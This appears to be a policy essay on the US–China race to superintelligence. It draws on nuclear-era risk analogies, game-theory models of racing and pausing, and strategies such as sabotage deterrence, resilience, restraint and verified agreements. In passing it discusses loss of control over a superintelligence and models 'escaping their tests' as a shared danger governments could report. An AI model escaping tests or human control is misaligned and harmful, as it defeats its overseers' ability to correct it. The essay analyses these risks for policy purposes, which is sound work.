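In 1942, physicists on the American atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might start a nuclear chain reaction in the air or the sea. Pearl Buck described the episode in a 1959 article after talking to Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. She wrote that Compton would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also quotes him as saying that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because anyone who strictly believed the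 second would not have accepted even a three-in-a-million risk.

Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, denied that there was ever such a probability. He said that ignition was impossible and that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In a 1991 interview with John Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he added that Compton had never seen the calculations. Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, because Compton never corrected her. When Kent enquired in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Horgan's article misreports the figure as one in three million.

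The figure is some evidence of how much risk a leader of the project thought he could defend in public, but it is worthless as an estimate of the danger. A three-in-a-million chance of killing all of the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 equals about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war was killing on an average day. The risk is also almost 100,000 times lower than the 29% in the first table, even though Compton was thinking of a survival stake and an exceptionally brutal enemy.

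Expert calculations can also be wrong. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls that the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, expected a yield of six megatons and got 15. Suppose experts calculate that the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion, but one in 1,000 such calculations contains a serious mistake, and the risk in those cases is 1%. The real risk is then about one in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

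The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. PC Gamer reported in 2025 that his own estimate was 90%. Companies would probably publish much lower figures. Calculating the constant would still be useful if they had to show their reasoning, which Compton never did.

### Kennedy's odds

President Kennedy and his advisers judged the danger of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 very differently, though his handling of it is sometimes taken as proof that leaders will run enormous risks for their country's standing. His speechwriter Theodore Sorensen reported that Kennedy put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compares this with the advisers' views. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put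 the risk at one in 100, and Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, feared he might not live to see another Saturday. Hellman's own estimate for full-scale nuclear war is above 10%, partly because the Americans didn't know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes.

The missiles in Cuba did little to change the military balance. McNamara argued at the time that the Soviet Union could already hit the United States from its own territory. But Kennedy had publicly promised not to allow such missiles. Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* reports that on the first day of the crisis Kennedy told his advisers, "Last month I should have said we don't care." But he thought that doing nothing after making the promise would increase the danger. A leader who declares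 that the winner of the AI race wins everything could trap himself in the same way.

Kennedy's one-in-three risk of nuclear war was extreme by the break-even formula. Even if confronting Moscow was certain to protect the stake and doing nothing was certain to lose it, the risk was worth taking only if losing the stake would be at least a third as bad as the war. It is hard to believe that leaving the missiles in Cuba would have been that bad.

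Still, Kennedy did not set those odds as a standard. He gave his estimate only later, as Hellman notes elsewhere, and it was of the chance of war, which might not have become an all-out nuclear exchange. Some of the danger would have existed even if he had done nothing. When the crisis worsened, he reduced the risk by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. His conduct is better evidence that leaders can stumble into risks they would never have chosen than that such risks are acceptable.

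People in other countries had no say when Kennedy and Khrushchev risked nuclear war. In *One Step from Nuclear War*, Sherwin (2012) imagines the war they avoided, in which more than 200 million North Americans die and nobody can count the dead in Western Europe, Africa and Asia.

### The case for accepting a high risk against a hostile rival

Supporters of racing can argue that all these comparisons are irrelevant, because operating a reactor or a particle collider doesn't involve an enemy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk from the technology. They also quote a congressional commission on China, which in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

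The argument is powerful if its assumptions hold. If a hostile government were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and would use it to rule the world permanently, L would be 1 or more, because some people would prefer death to life under that rule. With L at 1.5, c at zero and q₀ and q₁ at their original values, the break-even risk would be 55%. Caution would also do less good if the rival stayed reckless. Racing might help safety research, since researchers learn most from studying advanced models and can use them as assistants.

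The weakest part of the argument is the probability that falling behind would end a country's independence, which was 0.9% in the invented example used earlier to classify stakes. Even if racing removed that danger completely, it would justify an added risk of only 0.9% when c is zero and 0.09% when c is nine. To justify an added risk of 29%, a government would need good evidence that caution raised the chance of conquest by about 20 percentage points.

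Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that racing helps safety as much as its supporters hope. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Tests that reveal a danger are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Even if an AGI were perfectly obedient, its owner could misuse it, or a frightened rival could start a war. Addressing those dangers requires laws and agreements, which faster AI research does little to speed up.

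When the Allies feared a German bomb in 1942, they came much closer to meeting the argument's conditions, because they were already at war with a government that conquered and murdered on a vast scale. The United States and China are at peace, both can retaliate with nuclear weapons, and neither has shown that it is close to an AI that could change that. If one of them got close, the other could reasonably accept more risk than it should now, but only if speeding up would reduce the danger of conquest.

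## How the rival's reaction changes the answer

The break-even formula assumes that the rival behaves the same whether a state races or not. But China might respond to American haste by speeding up, and to American caution by slowing down, catching up or overtaking. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can include these responses. It shows that a state's best policy can change from caution to haste just because its expectations of its rival change.

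### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two equally capable countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which accounts for dangers such as loss of control, misuse and war.

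Suppose A is 10, B is 2, x is 25% and c is 1. The table gives the average payoffs, with the American one first.

| | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| United States is careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| United States accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets more by accelerating. China is in the same position, so both accelerate and get 5, though both would have got 6 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs change if c is 4:

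| | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| United States is careful | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| United States accelerates | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Accelerating is now worthwhile only if the rival also accelerates. Both countries do best if both are careful, but a country that wrongly trusts its rival to be careful gets nothing. This is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

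By accelerating, a country gains g = (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of being first, which is 2 in both tables. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if g is larger than c and in a trust dilemma if g is smaller. In a trust dilemma, a country should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival is being careful is above g/c. The countries need less trust in each other when the shared danger is worse, because a larger c lowers this threshold. It is 50% in the second table and would be 10% if c were 20.

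*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. (The printed table swaps the last two payoffs, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival does.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This result depends on winning alone being worth only a fifth as much as mutual restraint. If winning alone were worth 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each state would do better by racing whatever its rival did.

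Countries can also watch each other and adjust over several years. In many repeated games, the threat of later retaliation keeps both sides cooperating, but AGI weakens this threat because its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues include in their model the benefits countries get from ordinary AI while they wait. If g is 2 and c is 1, and each country sticks to one policy, careful development is stable only if its benefits in each round exceed those of accelerating alone by a large enough margin. The required margin is 0.11 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 1 if it has a 50% chance. Cooperation is therefore easier to establish while AGI still seems distant.

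### Why knowing more about a rival can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and more safety makes it slower. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds another team winning. If e is 1, a team considers another team's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

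Suppose there are two teams, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each should choose a safety level of 1/(2e), up to the maximum of 1. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level can be no higher than the gap between their capabilities divided by e, because above that level the other team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking.

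| Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know neither capability | Chance of disaster if they know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

Teams that don't know who is ahead keep some precautions because they may be winning anyway, but if they learn they are almost level, they know that a small cut in safety could decide the race. With e at 1 and a gap of 0.1, the chance of avoiding disaster is only 10%. Discovering a large gap makes a race safer, but large gaps are less common.

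*Racing to the precipice* also finds that extra teams can add to the danger. In the version of its model where teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', five teams with maximum enmity would have an 80% chance of disaster. Several companies in the United States are within months of one another, so Washington could reduce the danger by easing the race among them, even if China changed nothing.

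Kreps, by contrast, thinks uncertainty about rivals makes war more likely. Both claims can be true, because the race model leaves out war. Inspectors could reduce both dangers by checking whether a country is keeping an agreement without revealing exactly how good its models are.

### When a pause serves a country's own interest

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than total defeat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption and ask when two self-interested states would pause work on superintelligence. Their answer depends on four quantities:

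- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and other resources. It is zero if the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be for both states, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far luck can overcome the capability gap.

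A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C in a catastrophe. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the mathematical constant. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. If the racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses and still wins causes no catastrophe.

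Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state should pause if its rival also pauses when

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))q − 1

and should pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)q − 1

These thresholds produce four outcomes. In "preemption", both states race. In "trust", it is stable for both to race or for both to pause, so each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In "subversion", the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the weaker state races to overtake it. In "safe harmony", both pause. The table applies the formulas with σ set to 0.1. At that value, a gap of 0.2 gives the leader an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

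| Capability gap | W | Preemption | Middle range | Safe harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | C below 1.59 | Trust | C above 8.86 |
| 0 | 0.7 | C below 0.81 | Trust | C above 5.91 |
| 0.2 | 1 | C below 1.35 | Subversion | C above 3.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | C below 0.65 | Subversion | C above 2.19 |

Suppose two states are evenly matched and W is 1. If one pauses, the other can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing, but this is worthwhile only if C is below 1.59. If C is 3, both states prefer a joint pause, but neither will pause if the other races. If C is above 8.86, each will pause whatever the other does.

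Reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers every threshold, because a state has less to fear from losing. More uncertainty also lowers the thresholds. If σ doubles to 0.2, racing raises the chance of winning only to 68%, and the thresholds for evenly matched states fall to 0.76 and 2.16.

Classifying the stake as rank or survival therefore affects which game the states are playing. W corresponds to L in the break-even formula, where a rank stake had an illustrative value of 0.2. With W at 0.2 and the states level, preemption disappears, and each state should pause even against a racing rival once C exceeds 0.97. Two governments that have only rank at stake but describe it as survival could persuade themselves to race when neither needs to.

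#### The 15% risk

The 15% figure comes from surveys about the total risk from advanced AI. Roussel and colleagues cite results in which 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. A state that pauses still runs some of that risk. In the earlier estimates for a three-month American slowdown, racing adds between 0.2 and 3.2 percentage points.

The same figure also determines how much speed a state gains by racing, but risk and speed need not rise together. If racing added only three points of risk but gave the same advantage in speed, C would have to be about 12 before evenly matched states with W at 1 would agree to pause, and about 55 before either would pause alone. If the gain in speed shrank along with the risk, as the formulas assume, those thresholds would be 3.3 and 4.7. An adviser can therefore learn little about the United States and China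 from the exact thresholds. The effect of W is more reliable, because a smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier under either assumption.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, which would make a pause more likely. They cite polls, the AI safety summits and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. Many Americans are concerned (in one poll, 64% wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe), but President Trump cancelled Biden's order, so public concern doesn't reliably lead to policy.

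### How talk of survival can put survival at stake

A state that expects to fall permanently behind can also try to stop the leader by force. Pruet and colleagues compare two cases. If AI improves gradually, the weaker state has little reason to attack, because it would lose by attacking and could tolerate the results of waiting. If a small lead could suddenly become decisive, waiting might be worse than war. They add a middle case, "spiky" AI, which is exceptionally good at a few things, such as cyber operations, but unremarkable at the rest.

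Suppose an attack would certainly stop the leader's project, but the weaker state would lose, on average, a tenth of everything it values. Attacking makes sense only if the weaker state thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the project will end that state's independence. It might put that chance at 1% if the leader progresses gradually and at 50% if the leader gains an abrupt advantage. The leader can raise that estimate by describing the race as a fight for survival.

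*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's Day After AGI exercises, which rehearse AI crises. Each scenario is both an acute threat to American security or the economy and a sign that AI is about to transform the world. A simulated national security adviser guides the participants as they work out what the scenario means. Role-play is weak evidence of what a government would do when lives were at risk, but it can expose mistaken assumptions before a real crisis does.

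Katzke and Futerman argue that the weaker state's reason to attack is also a reason not to race. A race to superintelligence, they say, makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and governments know it. If so, rivals have good reason to attack before the project is finished. The racing state could avoid this only if its rivals didn't understand the danger, couldn't detect a project that would need enormous data centres, or thought they could win the race themselves, in which case the racing state's victory would be far from assured.

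The same assumptions make loss of control more likely. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve very rapidly, because other states could keep up with slower progress. Researchers would then have little time to check whether their methods of control still worked. Even a successful project could endanger American democracy, because the few people who controlled the AI would have the same advantage over American courts, voters and soldiers as over China.

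This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to race because the winner will dominate the world. It is much weaker against people who want a lead in chips or better military software, and Katzke and Futerman say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. They also concede that a rational state might still race. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, the United States would do better to hold back.

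### Reducing the stake instead of accepting more risk

#### Threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe the great powers are already approaching this situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt.

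The threat of sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. In the first payoff table, a country gains one point by accelerating while its rival is careful. If accelerating also meant a certain loss of more than one point, that incentive would disappear. If sabotage had only a 25% chance of succeeding, the loss when it succeeded would have to be more than four points.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives the whole argument about a 25% chance of being right. He estimates a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China will then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. These are personal judgements, but they show that the argument depends on all three happening.

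Deterrence also needs a recognisable line that the other side must not cross, and AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch. A country could expand its project in small steps, none of them alarming enough to provoke a response. Delaney replies that ambiguity can deter too, and that gradually rising pressure leaves time to negotiate. He thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also limit its own in exchange for an American slowdown. But the threat of sabotage works only if each country can see and reach the other's projects, which conflicts with both countries' interest in protecting their models from theft.

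A one-in-four chance of success is too low for a policy whose failure could start a nuclear war. The possibility of sabotage still gives both governments a reason to negotiate. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

#### Resilience

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. They draw on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

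Resilience lowers what Roussel and colleagues call W. A country that can withstand a rival's breakthrough loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to race or attack. It also doesn't have to trust its rival or inspect anything, which makes resilience the easiest of these strategies to begin alone. But resilience to Chinese weapons would offer little protection against an American AI that escaped control, and China might not be able to tell whether a system that counters its forces is purely defensive.

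#### Visible restraint

The leader can also try to convince its rivals that it would not use superintelligence to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest distinguish signals that would be damaging to fake or abandon from guarantees that make an attack difficult or impossible. For example, a president could make a public promise, or developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules their models follow.

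A country might break such a promise if it gained overwhelming power and no longer cared about the consequences, or if a later president had different aims. Patell and Guest accept that restraint would be hard to prove if everyone knew the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

Real rivals are less certain. Suppose Chinese planners see an even chance that such an advantage is possible, an even chance that the United States would get it if so, and an even chance that it would then use the advantage to destroy their government. The danger is then 12.5%, enough to justify the attack in the earlier example. If American restraint halved the last probability, the danger would fall to about 6% and waiting would be the better choice, so even partial reassurance can be useful.

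Patell and Guest argue that the purpose of restraint is to protect the United States from a war, although some Americans may see it as a concession. They add that during the Cold War, Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. Company behaviour also matters, because Chinese military researchers have treated Google DeepMind's achievements as part of American state power.

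#### Verified agreements

A promise to be careful is easier to trust if the other side can check it. But Katzke and Futerman explain that arms control is rare because inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, and a state may refuse if they would also learn military secrets. The problem is worst for technologies like AI, which are used throughout the economy and have civilian uses that look like military ones.

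Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence projects would be easier to verify than limits on AI in general, because such projects would need exceptionally large data centres that states could keep separate from military systems. They acknowledge that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would make verification harder. Their argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. Commercial laboratories are already using their best models to develop better ones, so a superintelligence project might look like ordinary business. Efficiency gains would also make it easier to hide. If the computing needed for a given ability fell 2.5-fold a year, a project that required 100,000 chips today would require only 6,400 in three years.

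Verification doesn't have to be perfect. If g/c is 50%, inspections that leave each government 80% sure the other won't cheat are good enough. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that dangers that accumulate over time could also create conditions for cooperation. But the danger alone won't produce an agreement if each side still expects the other to cheat.

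#### A shared or negotiated lead

The United States could offer to keep China roughly level with it, or the two countries could develop superintelligence together. Either would make it less likely that one suddenly dominated the other. But the race models suggest that being level can also be dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger is greatest when the teams know they are level, because the smallest cut in safety can then decide who wins.

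A negotiated lead might be safer. The United States would stay ahead but accept limits on how it used its advantage, and would guarantee China a share of the economic and medical benefits. That would reduce enmity while leaving the United States far enough ahead to be careful. But Beijing would have to accept second place and would need strong assurances about its nuclear deterrent. A joint project would avoid that difficulty but require the two governments to share their most valuable secrets, which seems unlikely while they are arguing over chips and model distillation.

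These strategies work best together. The United States can start with resilience and restraint on its own. Both make a verified agreement easier to reach because each side would lose less if the other cheated.

### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS (2026), which described the prospects for diplomacy as having improved. President Trump's speech at the United Nations that September made a broad international agreement look less likely, though he might still accept a narrow one with China.

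A contribution to a collection from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that sweeping agreements may be unrealistic because talk of an AI race makes cooperation look like surrender. It recommends small practical steps, citing Cold War hotlines. A hotline wouldn't slow a race, but it could keep a government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. Governments could also exchange reports of models escaping their tests, which would reveal a shared danger without revealing how to build a better model.

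### When a state should change its position

The most useful evidence about whether China is racing for an exclusive lead in AI is what its laboratories do. Most of the leading ones release their best models for anyone to download, which suggests they aren't seeking such a lead. If they stopped, and the government also gathered scarce chips into one secret project, the United States should think it more likely that China was racing. Closed models alone would be weak evidence, since a company might want to charge for them. The United States should first ask for an explanation or an inspection, because speeding up at once could start the race it feared.

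Even if China's policy stays the same, faster AI progress could give its leaders more reason to fear an abrupt defeat, for example if automated research turned a six-month American lead into the equivalent of several years. The United States should offer reassurance before that happens, while its promises are still easy to believe. If China dispersed its nuclear forces or put them on alert after an American breakthrough, that would be a clear sign that it thought its survival was at stake.

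New evidence about safety can change the game in either direction. If models kept escaping their tests after companies had fixed the known faults, c would rise and both countries would have a stronger interest in slowing down, provided each believed the evidence. If researchers instead found reliable ways to control AI, c would fall, and a trust dilemma could turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would be tempted to accelerate again, even though the winner might still threaten the loser. An agreement based only on fear of losing control could then collapse, so it should also limit what the leader may do with its advantage.
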